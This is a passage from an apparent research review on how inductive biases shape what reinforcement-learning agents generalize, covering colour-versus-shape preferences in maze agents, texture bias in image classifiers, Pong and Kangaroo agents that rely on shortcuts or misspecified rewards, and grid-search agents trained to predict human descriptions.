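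$$v=\phi\cdot Sw,\qquad p=\frac{e^{v}}{1+e^{v}}$$

Next, the method simulates training. It nudges *w* uphill 100 times on the objective

$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal, and the second rewards keeping some randomness, so the simulated agent never becomes perfect. The slope of *J* is proportional to 1 − τ*v*, so learning stops once the goal's value, *v*, reaches 1/τ. For a second training goal, the simulation continues from the final *w*.

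To predict a choice between two new objects, the method computes each object's value and makes the probability of choosing it proportional to *e* raised to that value. "Reach neither" counts as an option with value zero. Finally, an outer loop adjusts *S*, τ and the starting level of *w* until the predictions match real agents' choices as closely as possible. The method fits 57 numbers in total, all shared across agents.

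A small example shows why crosses and diamonds behave differently. If *w* starts at zero and training on a goal φ runs until learning stops, the value of any other object φ′ is

$$v'=\frac{1}{\tau}\times\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{T}\phi}{\phi\cdot SS^{T}\phi}$$

The fraction measures how similar the object is to the goal, using *SS*ᵀ, a table of similarities between features. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, so a fully learned goal has a value of 1.43. In their table, "cross" has a strength of 8.88, "red" 4.52 and "diamond" 3.50. The table also includes smaller numbers for spillover between features.

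An agent trained on a red cross is given a choice between a blue cross, which has the right shape, and a red ring, which has the right colour. The formula gives the blue cross a value of 0.90 and the red ring 0.35. The predicted choices are 50% for the cross, 29% for the ring and 21% for neither. If the agent is trained on a red diamond instead, only the strength of the shape changes. A blue diamond then gets a value of 0.60, slightly below the red ring's 0.68, so the agent is predicted to favour colour.

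The same arithmetic explains why old goals persist. After training on blue diamonds, the agent values a blue diamond at 1.43. It then trains on red crosses, with no blue diamonds present to earn a reward or penalty. This second stage changes *w* only in the direction that raises the value of red crosses. That direction hardly overlaps with blue diamonds, so their value only falls to 1.30. An agent trained only on red crosses would value blue diamonds at −0.12.

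Brown and Young tested their method on real agents by measuring the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where zero is perfect. Treating all outcomes as equally likely scored 0.368, and their method scored 0.151. Adding up separate values for colour and shape can't do better than 0.125 on these agents, even when the values are fitted to each agent directly. A version of the method that considered only the last training goal scored 0.204, so the first goal matters too.

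### Why the mazes disagree

Both groups trained their agents on ordinary three-channel colour images with the same algorithm, so neither the image format nor the algorithm alone explains why one group found a preference for colour and the other a preference for shape.

Resolution explains part of it. In the original mazes, an object might cover one to four pixels, too few to show much of a shape. Brown and Young drew each square 16 pixels wide, which made shapes clear. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes also showed shapes clearly, and their agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

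The choice of colours looks more important. Yellow uses two grids and red only one, so replacing the yellow line with a red one removes half of its signal, while the gem keeps all of it. Brown and Young's red, blue and green use one grid each. Their agents also learned to reach black objects, so the floor must have been lighter than black. On a light floor, each coloured object probably shows up as a dark patch in the two grids its colour doesn't use. A red and a blue object of the same shape would then leave the same dark outline in the green grid, and a network could learn that outline regardless of colour. This would make shape carry over easily from one colour to another, but it is an inference from the design that neither group tested.

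The studies also used different networks. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used IMPALA, as Langosco and colleagues did, whereas Brown and Young used an older, simpler network with three convolutional layers. Nobody has compared the two networks on the same mazes, so the size of the network's effect is unknown. Brown and Young trained only one seed per agent, which would be a serious weakness in a comparison of two agents but matters less in averages over a hundred agents.

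An older result suggests that a general answer is unlikely. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave the children's test to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks sorted objects by shape more than by colour, as people do. But the strength of this preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seeds, even though they classified photographs almost equally well.

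### Shape and texture in image classifiers

A better-known dispute about human-like vision is over whether neural networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the outline of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while standard networks mostly answered "elephant". The usual score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. For years afterwards, researchers considered it settled that convolutional networks have a texture bias.

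That conclusion now looks doubtful. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave texture more weight, and that people had answered by clicking on icons that were silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut the picture into a few large tiles and shuffled them to disrupt the overall shape, used smaller tiles to disrupt local shape, and smoothed away texture or removed colour. Twenty people took the same test.

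| Share of normal accuracy kept | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, depended most on local shape, such as the contours of parts. Modern training alone removed much of that dependence. CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions, came closest to people. However, most of the pictures were ones that a ResNet-50 classified with great confidence, which may favour networks of that type.

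The score itself has also been criticized. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that a network recognizing 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one recognizing 80% and 20%. People also often disagreed about which texture the mixed pictures showed. With cleaner pictures and a score that uses the network's full ranking of labels, a standard ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is essentially no preference. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that blanking the texture outside the object raises a network's shape score, even though the network and the object's outline are unchanged.

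The older view still appears in recent work. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reported that standard image networks rely mainly on texture and that training with language moves them toward shape. It used mixed pictures of the kind that Kim and colleagues criticize, so its first finding is open to the same doubts. The second agrees with Burgert and colleagues' result for CLIP. It seems that training can make a network more or less reliant on shape, and that the apparent fixed texture bias in convolutional networks was at least partly a product of the test.

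This evidence suggests that a human-like shape bias is achievable, but it doesn't settle what a maze agent will do, because colour and texture are different cues and a maze agent usually starts from random weights.

### A designer who meant colour

Suppose someone trains a maze agent with a strong shape bias on yellow lines, then has it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It will go to the red line, which is correct if the designer wanted it to seek lines. But the designer may have wanted it to seek yellow things, perhaps because yellow marks the items to collect and the first batch happened to be lines. In that case the agent with the human-like bias misgeneralizes, and the original agent, which chose the gem 89% of the time, was doing nearly what the designer wanted.

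Let *s* be the probability that the agent follows shape and *m* the probability that the designer meant shape. The chance that the agent does what the designer intended is

$$sm+(1-s)(1-m)$$

If designers mean shape 90% of the time, an agent that follows shape 11% of the time does what the designer intended in 19% of cases, and one that follows shape 89% of the time does so in 81%. If designers are evenly split, every agent is right half the time whatever its bias, so a shape bias only changes which designers get the behaviour they intended.

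The best argument for the shape bias is that *m* is probably high when people want a kind of object. Words such as "cup" and "chair" name things that share a shape, and Kucker and colleagues trace children's shape bias to this regularity in the language they hear. On this account, children learn the bias from what speakers tend to mean, so it should help an agent to the extent that its designer resembles those speakers.

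Some designers don't want a network to favour shape over colour. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on medical images, removing colour badly hurt accuracy on most of the collections, because much of the diagnostic information is in the colour of skin or stained tissue. They cite earlier researchers on skin lesions who warned against pushing such networks toward shape. A driving system needs both rules, because it must use colour to tell whether a traffic light means stop or go, but must still recognise a school bus that has been painted red.

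Children choose between shape and colour better than a fixed shape bias would allow, because hearing an adjective shifts their attention to colour or texture. They rely on an expectation about how people use words, which doesn't apply to a reward for reaching a yellow line because the reward contains no words.

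## Atari agents that see objects instead of pixels

In the Atari game Pong, the player slides a paddle up and down one side of the screen to return a ball, and a computer-controlled opponent does the same on the other side. Final scores run from −21 to 21. The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the height of the ball with a small delay, so an agent can position its own paddle correctly by watching either the ball or the opponent. This choice closely resembles the one between the red line and the yellow gem, except that the ball and the opponent play quite different parts in the game.

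Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that trained agents watch the opponent. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were correlated above 0.99. The ball also flickers on an Atari screen, which may make the paddle easier to track.

They first noticed this in an agent trained on a description of the objects in a scene instead of on raw pixels. This approach, called object-centric reinforcement learning, is the most literal way to give a machine the object prior that people bring to a game. A program called OCAtari read each object's kind, position, size and colour from the game's memory, so the agent didn't have to learn to find objects.

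### How a decision tree exposed the shortcut

The agents in that study, SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), make decisions in steps that a person can read. The first step lists the objects and their properties. Fixed functions then compute relations between objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers through PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Another program then copies the network's choices into a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests on the numbers.

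In Skiing, one of these decision trees steered right because a flag was more than 15 pixels away, a sensible reason. In Pong, the tree tested the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. To check whether agents relied on the opponent's paddle, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The scores of SCoBots and ordinary pixel agents, all trained on normal Pong, fell to about the level of random play.

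People had inspected Pong agents before without noticing this. The usual tool is an importance map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the agent's decision. On Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But a map shows only that an object matters, not how the agent uses it. An agent that looks at the opponent's paddle to aim its return could produce the same map as one that simply copies the paddle's height.

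### Testing on easier games

Most robustness tests make a task harder, so a lower score is hard to interpret, because people do worse too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) made the games easier instead. Anyone who can cross a road between moving cars can cross it when the cars have stopped. If a trained agent can't, its skill depended on something other than what its designers thought it had learned.

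The simplified games came from a tool introduced in *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) that edits an Atari game's memory while it runs. In its "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent's paddle freezes after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit the ball back. The tool determines the ball's direction from its successive positions and, while the ball is heading toward the agent, keeps writing the opponent's old paddle position back into memory. Every return is then a separating example, because the ball and the opponent's paddle indicate different positions when the agent has to choose where to move.

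PPO agents trained on normal Pong averaged 16.0 points in that game but −12.6 against the lazy opponent. Agents trained against the lazy opponent from the start reached 18.1, so the altered game is learnable. People who tried both versions played poorly, averaging −13.7 in the normal game and −12.2 in the altered one, a difference well within the spread between players. The agents' score against the lazy opponent was therefore about the same as a person's ordinary score, and their failure to generalize shows only in the drop from their normal-game score. The human averages are rough, since as few as three people may have played each game.

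The 2025 study repeated the comparison on 15 games with far more people. It recruited 160 and reports analysing 128 in one place and 134 in another. On 13 of the 15 games, people scored higher on the simplified version. The trained agents, both object-based agents and pixel agents using several standard algorithms, mostly scored lower, often by a large margin. Some of this difference arises because people can keep learning while they play an altered game, whereas the agents' training had ended.

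Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *JAXtari*, for which they rewrote the games from scratch so that researchers could edit the rules directly. PPO agents tended to lose points on modified versions of 15 of these games. This isn't an independent replication, because overlapping teams around one laboratory in Darmstadt produced all the Atari studies discussed here.

### What the object-based agents gained

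Delfosse and colleagues' 2025 study directly tested whether object-based input helps. It helped when the researchers changed colours. The input nearly guarantees this, because repainting a car hardly alters a list of positions. The decision-tree agents also lost less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games. However, most gameplay changes still caused large drops in the object-based agents' performance.

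IMPALA, a training method that learns from pixels and has no object bias, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games when they were altered. Its average score still stayed above the human average because it had started so high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent plays at five times the human level and loses 60% of its score, while another plays at 0.8 times the human level and loses 20%. The first ends at twice the human level and the second at 0.64 times. A designer who cares about scores on the altered game would choose the first agent. The losses are more relevant to whether an agent learned what the designer intended, and the decision-tree agents did better on that measure. But the two kinds of agent differ in much more than their object bias, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap the bias explains.

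Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, ran a cleaner comparison by changing only how the input describes objects and keeping the network and training the same. They scored agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. Over 13 games, an agent that received objects' positions on the screen scored 0.54, below the 0.69 of an agent that saw only pixels. The object-based agent scored 1.10 when it instead received each object's position relative to the player's character.

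The relative version also lost only 4% of its score on the HackAtari variations, against 30% for the version with screen positions. The reason is simple subtraction. If **p** is an object's position and **a** is the position of the player's character, the agent receives

$$\Delta\mathbf{p}=\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{a}$$

Shifting the whole scene changes both positions by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. In the game Asterix, a cauldron five pixels to the agent's right looks the same to the agent on every platform, so the agent needs to learn the correct response only once.

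The gain came from measuring positions relative to a reference object, which is a more specific assumption than "the world contains objects". Derstroff and colleagues had to choose that object for each game, and in table football they chose the ball instead of a player. Their method removes fixed screen positions as a cue but leaves other cues in place. In Pong, for example, the ball and the opponent's paddle are at nearly the same height whether measured from the agent's own paddle or from the edge of the screen.

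### Why an object prior can't pick out the ball

The ball is an object, and so is the paddle. An object prior makes rules about objects more probable than rules about scattered pixels, and it favours "follow the ball" and "follow the opponent's paddle" equally. If it multiplies the prior probability of each by the same factor *c*, the odds between them are

$$\frac{c\,P(\text{ball})}{c\,P(\text{paddle})}=\frac{P(\text{ball})}{P(\text{paddle})}$$

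and *c* cancels. As in CoinRun, ordinary games then barely move the odds. This also explains why the same agents could cope with new colours and still fail against a lazy opponent. The prior had made rules about pixels less likely, but it had nothing to say about which object to follow.

A person's physics prior favours the ball, because only the ball touches the player's paddle. Most people also know what a bat and ball are for.

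Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, make the same diagnosis and propose giving agents the missing knowledge about causes. Their program, COMET, looks for the rules that determine how a game changes. It records the game's memory during play, then searches for short formulas that predict each object's properties from the stored numbers. For example, the ball's height is the number in a certain memory cell minus 14. It then looks for formulas that predict how those numbers change, and a language model labels what each one means. An agent that planned with such a model could work out where the ball was going without looking at the opponent.

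From one episode of Pong played by a person, about 8,000 steps long, COMET correctly found the ball's horizontal and vertical speeds. But it also inferred that a paddle moves at the ball's vertical speed, when the true rule is that the opponent moves down if the ball is below it. COMET was designed to avoid misleading correlations, but its search chose the wrong rule because it was simpler and fitted nearly every step. Dillies and colleagues suggest changing the ball's speed in memory to see whether the paddle's rule of movement changes with it, which amounts to making an example by hand that separates the two rules. They trained no agent on the extracted models, so they did not test whether a correct model would have fixed the agents' behaviour.

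### Hiding the background

A much simpler remedy worked on Pong. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) introduced OCCAM, which finds the objects in each frame and blanks out everything else before passing the picture to an ordinary convolutional network. They compared four agents, each given a different kind of masked picture, with one given plain frames and one given a list of object properties. All six scored a perfect 21 on normal Pong.

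| What the agent received | Score against lazy opponent | Score against hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain greyscale frames | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Objects as they look, on a blank background | 20 | 21 |
| A white box for each object | 11.3 | 21 |
| A box whose colour shows the kind of object | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate picture for each kind of object | 12.4 | 21 |
| A list of object properties | −21 | −20.9 |

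The masked pictures still contained the opponent's paddle in normal Pong, so these agents could have learned to follow it. They mostly learned to follow the ball, whereas the agent with the list failed completely. Both kinds of agent had an object prior, in that both received the scene already divided into objects, but the form of that input determined which object they relied on.

Blüml and colleagues attribute the difference to locality. A convolutional network detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, and the ball is the object that comes close to the agent's paddle. In a list, no object is next to any other, and the opponent's height is one number among several. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the agent given plain frames also used a convolutional network, and Pong has very little background to hide. The results also rest on three training runs per input, and for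 two of the masks the plausible range runs from slightly below zero to 20.

Masking also made agents more robust to colour changes in other games. It didn't protect them from rule changes, however. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, their scores fell sharply when the cars moved differently.

Masking hurt generalization in Riverraid, where the player flies along a river. The masks hide the river because it counts as background. The masked agents still learned the normal game as well as the pixel agent did, apparently by learning the river's course through play. But when the researchers changed the river's layout, the pixel agent kept 85% of its score and the masked agents kept only 33% to 37%. A person would hardly treat the river as irrelevant. The result is good evidence for the rival claim about human-like priors, at least for this way of building one in,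 because the same bias that removed an error in Pong created another in Riverraid.

### Letting a person edit the agent

Because every step of a SCoBot is readable, a person who finds a bad rule can remove what it depends on. Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects their Pong agent could consider and retrained it. It then played well in both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. It had learned to hit steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach.

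Despite their readable design, SCoBots scored at least about as well as pixel agents on all nine games in the study. They also coped with imperfect input, which matters because a real agent wouldn't have access to the game's memory. When the researchers hid 5% of objects at random and added noise to the positions of the rest, neural-network versions of the agents learned comparable policies on every game except Kangaroo.

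The repair worked because a person already knew that the ball mattered and the opponent's position didn't. The object-based description made this knowledge easy to apply, because a person can simply remove the opponent from a list of objects but would find it very hard to edit a network's weights to ignore it. This advantage of sharing people's concepts comes from a person inspecting the agent, not from the agent generalizing better by itself. The edit could also make the agent play worse, because a good player might use the opponent's position to aim.

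### Three games and three kinds of failure

A lower score on an altered game isn't enough to identify the kind of failure. Pong is the best candidate for goal misgeneralization, and Delfosse and colleagues present it alongside CoinRun as an example in their 2024 HackAtari study. The reward was correct, and agents scored well until the opponent stopped moving. If an agent then keeps its paddle level with the motionless one, it is competently pursuing the proxy goal "stay level with the opponent".

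Yet the agent's goal could equally be to return the ball, with the agent relying on the opponent's paddle to locate it. The paddle would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training without being the reason it is right. Under either description, the agent would make the same movements against a lazy opponent, and its play would collapse with the opponent hidden, because it would lose both its cue and its supposed goal. "Shortcut" is the safer label. Under the test that Shah and colleagues proposed, we would also want to know whether a little extra training restores good play. The agents that mastered the lazy version can't show this, because they trained on it from the beginning.

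Agents trained on Freeway with moving traffic did badly when the cars were stopped, which looks like a capability failure. The chicken can walk straight across safely, so an agent that had learned to cross while avoiding cars should find the game trivial, and the agents showed no sign of pursuing a different goal. According to Blüml and colleagues, agents' policies in Freeway depend on predictable patterns of motion. The rules that COMET extracted show such patterns, with some cars moving at every step and others only every third or fourth frame. An agent can exploit these patterns without learning anything general about avoiding cars. If the agents did this, the shortcut would have caused the capability failure.

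In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys hold her child captive. Agents usually stay at the bottom and punch monkeys. This earns more points in total than rescuing the child, so the agents are doing what they were rewarded for. Delfosse and colleagues therefore classify it as a case of ill-defined rewards. In the terms used for CoinRun, it is reward misspecification, though it resembles goal misgeneralization. The behaviour also appeared in the rebuilt games of *JAXtari*, as one would expect if the scoring causes it.

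Unedited SCoBots scored well but didn't complete the levels, even though their list of objects included the mother, the child and the monkeys. When the researchers added a reward based on the mother's distance from the child, the agents completed the level every time.

Removing the monkeys and the falling coconuts made the agents fail in a different way. In the 2024 study, people's average score rose from 2,344 to 12,200 because they could now climb freely to the child. PPO agents trained on the normal game fell from 1,838 to 0. Agents trained on this version from the start also scored 0, so a punching habit learned in the normal game can't be the whole explanation. With no monkeys to punch, an agent gets no reward until it has climbed a long way, and these agents never got that far. People didn't have to discover the reward by accident, because a mother separated from her child gives a player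 an obvious reason to climb.

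## Grid-search agents trained on human descriptions

A programmer who gives an Atari agent a list of objects builds in one human expectation. Other human expectations are hard to write down, such as which arrangements of coloured squares look deliberate. In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) tried to teach an agent these expectations by having it predict people's descriptions of patterns while it learned to search for the patterns.

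### Learning to learn

Their agent learned by meta-learning, which trains a system on many related tasks so that it gets better at learning the next one. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, explain the idea with a biologist who discovers an insect species and measures three specimens, at 16, 12 and 15 centimetres. Their average is 14.3. But suppose that the mean lengths of insect species cluster around 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 3, and that individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2. Bayes' rule weights each piece of information by one over its variance, so the best estimate of this species' mean is

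$$\frac{10/9+(16+12+15)/4}{1/9+3/4}\approx 13.8$$

A neural network can learn to make nearly the same prediction without the formula. In an outer loop, training adjusts the network's weights over many invented species. In an inner loop, the weights stay fixed, and the network's predictions improve as it reads lengths from a single species. The trained weights store the expectation that insects are about 10 centimetres long.

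A bias learned through meta-learning is human-like only if the training tasks make it so. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives an example in which meta-learning on one set of labelled objects should produce a shape bias, while flipping the test labels should produce a colour bias.

### The search task

Kumar and colleagues' agent saw a 4 by 4 board of grey tiles with one red tile showing. Each move uncovered a red or white tile, and the board ended when the agent had found all the red ones. It gained 1 point for a red tile and 5 for the last one, and lost 1 for a white tile and 2 for choosing a tile it had already uncovered. To do well, it had to guess the whole pattern from a few tiles. The agent was a network whose weights changed over a million training episodes, and it had a memory that let it adapt to what it had uncovered on the current board.

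There are 65,536 ways to colour 16 tiles in two colours. To find the ones that people expect, the researchers used a method from *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020). Ordinary Gibbs sampling draws examples from a probability distribution too large to write out. It changes one part of an example at a time, choosing the new value according to its probability given all the other parts. Harrison and colleagues had people make that choice. In one of their experiments, a person moved a slider to adjust one component of a colour until it best matched a word such as "lavender", and the next person adjusted another component.

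Each person saw 15 of a board's 16 tiles and chose the colour of the hidden one, assuming that "a very simple rule" had produced the board. The next person received the updated board with a different tile hidden. 272 people worked on 100 such chains. Each chain started from a random board and went through all 16 tiles 15 times.

Suppose people think that a hidden tile is three times as likely to be red as white. If three quarters of them answer "red", the red version of the board will turn up three times as often as the white one. Repeating this for every tile makes each board appear about as often as people collectively expect. This assumes that people choose each colour in proportion to how likely they think it is. Harrison and colleagues show that random noise in people's judgments can produce this pattern, but the amount of noise affects how strongly the sample concentrates on the boards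 people consider most likely. They also warn that a sample from one country may not represent another. Because the question mentioned a simple rule, these boards show what people expect simple rules to produce, which is narrower than what they expect of grids in general.

Kumar and colleagues kept the 500 most frequent boards, called human boards here. For comparison, they trained a small network on these boards to predict a hidden tile from the other 15, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then repeated the sampling procedure with the network in place of people. The resulting machine boards had similar statistics to the human boards. They averaged 7.4 red tiles, compared with 8.4 on the human boards, a difference that was not statistically significant.

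Some boards are harder than others, so the researchers compared each player with a simple heuristic that uncovers random tiles next to known red ones. They ran it 1,000 times per board. If a player uncovers *w* white tiles, and the heuristic uncovers *m* on average with a standard deviation of *s*, the score is

$$z=\frac{w-m}{s}$$

For example, if the heuristic uncovers 5 white tiles on average with a standard deviation of 2, an agent that uncovers 3 gets a score of (3 − 5)/2 = −1. Lower scores are better.

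### People and agents find different boards easy

People did significantly better on the human boards than on the machine boards. The agent did significantly better on the machine boards, even though it had trained only on human ones.

This result extended one from *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020), which used 7 by 7 boards with red chains, trees or loops generated from explicit rules. As in the later study, a network made statistical copies of these boards. People did better on the rule-made boards and agents did better on the copies, although here separate agents had trained on each kind. In one example, people who had worked out that the pattern was a chain followed it without error, while agents kept uncovering blue tiles, which were penalized like the white tiles in the later study.

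When the researchers added a convolutional layer to help with local patterns, the agent beat people on the copies but still lost to them on the rule-made boards, so the agents were not simply worse at the game. The researchers conclude that the agents had learned statistical regularities that the rules produce, whereas people had inferred the rules.

The difference between people and agents does not hold for every rule. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested 800 people and four kinds of network, including transformers, on boards made by eight rules. On average, all four kinds did better on the statistical copies than on the boards made by rules. But the original kind of agent did better on real rectangles and crosses than on their copies, and people did not do significantly better on symmetric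 boards than on their copies.

### Predicting a description while searching

To give the agent people's expectations, Kumar and colleagues added a second job to its training. As well as choosing tiles, the agent had to predict a list of numbers, ψ, that described the complete board. Training minimized

$$L=L_{\text{search}}+c\,\operatorname{MSE}(\hat\psi,\psi)$$

where the first term comes from the search task, MSE is the average squared error of the agent's prediction, and *c*, set to about 0.49, controls how much the second job matters. The agent never received the description as an input, so it could play without one after training.

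The researchers compared four sources for these numbers:

- **Human descriptions.** People described each board in enough detail for someone else to redraw it. Each board got between 9 and 12 descriptions, which a pretrained language model converted into lists of 768 numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers.
- **Template descriptions.** A program listed the row and column of every red tile, and the same language model converted the text.
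- **Programs without learned abstractions.** A system called DreamCoder searched for short programs that draw each board by moving a pen. The commands were to go forward, turn, raise or lower the pen, and return to an earlier position after a detour. The numbers came from a network that guides DreamCoder's search.
- **Programs with learned abstractions.** DreamCoder could also turn sequences that it often reused into new commands. One such command drew a shape that a person had described as a U.

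They also trained an agent to predict the board itself, tile by tile. All the agents trained on human boards and then played new boards of both kinds.

| What the agent predicted during training | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| Template descriptions | Machine |
| Human descriptions | Human |
| Programs without learned abstractions | No significant difference |
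| Programs with learned abstractions | Human |

Of all the training signals, human descriptions gave the best performance on the human boards, far better than the plain agent (*p* < 0.0001), but agents trained on them did significantly worse than the plain agent on the machine boards (*p* = 0.021). Training on programs with learned abstractions also helped on human boards and hurt on machine boards. Training on template descriptions or on predicting the board itself improved performance on both.

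Literal text can be useful without making an agent more human-like. In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 60 grid tasks to predict template sentences about their own position, goal, progress and inventory. This sped up learning on many of the tasks, but the researchers did not compare the agents with people.

### Is abstraction the active ingredient?

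Kumar and colleagues argue that the agent became more human-like because the human descriptions and the richer programs both contain abstractions, such as lines, shapes and letters. The best evidence is that human descriptions were shorter than the templates, just as programs with learned commands were shorter than programs without them. Boards that people could describe briefly also tended to have short programs when DreamCoder could learn new commands, and this relationship was significantly weaker when it could not.

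A further control tested whether predicting any network's internal numbers would have the same effect. Agents that predicted the numbers inside an ordinary network trained to fill in hidden tiles improved on both kinds of board, but did not become selectively better on the human ones.

The evidence for programs is weaker than it looks in the table. Agents trained on programs without learned abstractions also scored slightly better on human boards, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.11). A significant difference for one kind of program and a non-significant difference for the other don't establish that the two kinds had different effects. In the language comparison, the templates differ from human descriptions in more than abstraction. They list coordinates, which a language model trained on ordinary sentences may represent poorly. The researchers suggest that templates containing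 the right abstractions might work as well as human descriptions. Testing such templates would separate the effect of abstraction from the effect of natural wording.

Human descriptions may also transmit something different from what people expect to see. In *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues, 2024), people passed 7 by 7 boards along a chain, as in the game of telephone. In some chains, each person reproduced the board from memory. In others, one person described the board and the next redrew it from the description. Using descriptions made the boards simpler and favoured patterns that are easy to name, such as checkerboards. The effect was larger for people than for GPT-4, which suggests that people's visual expectations differ from their verbal ones more than GPT-4's do. An agent trained on descriptions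 may therefore pick up a stronger preference for nameable patterns than people have when they look at a board.

One alternative uses people's behaviour instead of their descriptions. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) first trains a network on data generated by a Bayesian model with the desired prior, then tunes it on data from people's behaviour. It aims to predict that behaviour, so it doesn't show how an agent with such a prior would choose its goals.

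### Better on some boards and worse on others

The most informative result in the 2022 language study is that training on human descriptions made the agent worse on machine boards, where people do badly. If the descriptions had simply made the agent more capable, it should have improved on both kinds of board, as it did with template descriptions. Instead, it improved only on the boards where people do well.

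Bayesian reasoning predicts this kind of trade-off. The probabilities of all possible boards must add up to 1, so a prior that makes lines and U shapes more likely makes other patterns less likely. Binz and colleagues cite the general theorem that no learning algorithm beats another when averaged over all possible problems, so whether a human-like prior helps depends on which problems come up. As an invented example, suppose such a prior leads an agent to reveal 0.6 fewer white tiles on each human board but 0.2 more on each machine board. The prior then reduces the total number of white tiles revealed if more than a quarter of the boards are human ones.

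Part of the result may have a less interesting explanation. Every agent trained on human boards, so human descriptions may have made this one specialize more in those boards and do worse on others. The agents trained on templates and on the board itself are evidence against this, because they also improved on human boards but didn't get worse on others. However, they improved less, and specialization might only hurt performance on other boards when it is strong enough. Training some agents on machine boards, with people's descriptions of those boards, would help settle the question.

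The comparison with the plain agent is also flawed, because that agent's training settings were tuned separately and ended up different, including the batch size and activation function. The co-trained agents shared their settings, so comparisons among them are cleaner.

### Whether the bias extends beyond the training tasks

Methods like this may not give a network a prior at all. In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths reported that meta-learning on many small artificial languages, most of them simple, had given networks a Bayesian preference for simplicity. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that collections weighted towards more complex languages worked just as well, and that meta-learning on one suitable language could help as much as on 5,000. They concluded that the networks had learned reusable mechanisms,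 such as a way to count, rather than a preference for simple rules.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) tested one of McCoy and Griffiths's networks on a language in which every string has some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 *a*s, the network got a perfect score on the standard test, which covers only the 25 most common strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 *a*s, whereas a learner that had found the rule would be correct for any number. Longer training also made these networks worse on new strings. A Bayesian prior would normally protect against such overfitting.

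These criticisms concern language networks, but they point to a gap in the grid experiment. Kumar and colleagues tested their co-trained agents only on 4 by 4 boards, so an agent could do well by learning which tiles tend to go together in a U of that size, without learning a concept of a U that would work on a larger board. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) similarly concludes that meta-learning can pass on only the structure present in the training tasks.

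### From patterns to goals

In the grid task, red tiles earned points on every board, in training and at test, and the agent was uncertain only about where they were. An agent that uncovered too many white tiles had guessed the pattern badly, and no proxy goal would have earned it the same reward. The experiment comes close to the comparison needed to test the weaker claim about human-like priors, since it gives agents different biases and the same rewards. But it measures how well they reach a fixed goal, so it can't show that human descriptions make an agent more likely to choose the intended goal.

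An experiment by Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, did make the goal ambiguous during training. In each training room, one object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, and the agent earned a reward for choosing it. The agent could therefore earn the same reward by looking for the odd colour, the odd shape or the odd texture. In the test rooms, a different object was the odd one out on each feature.

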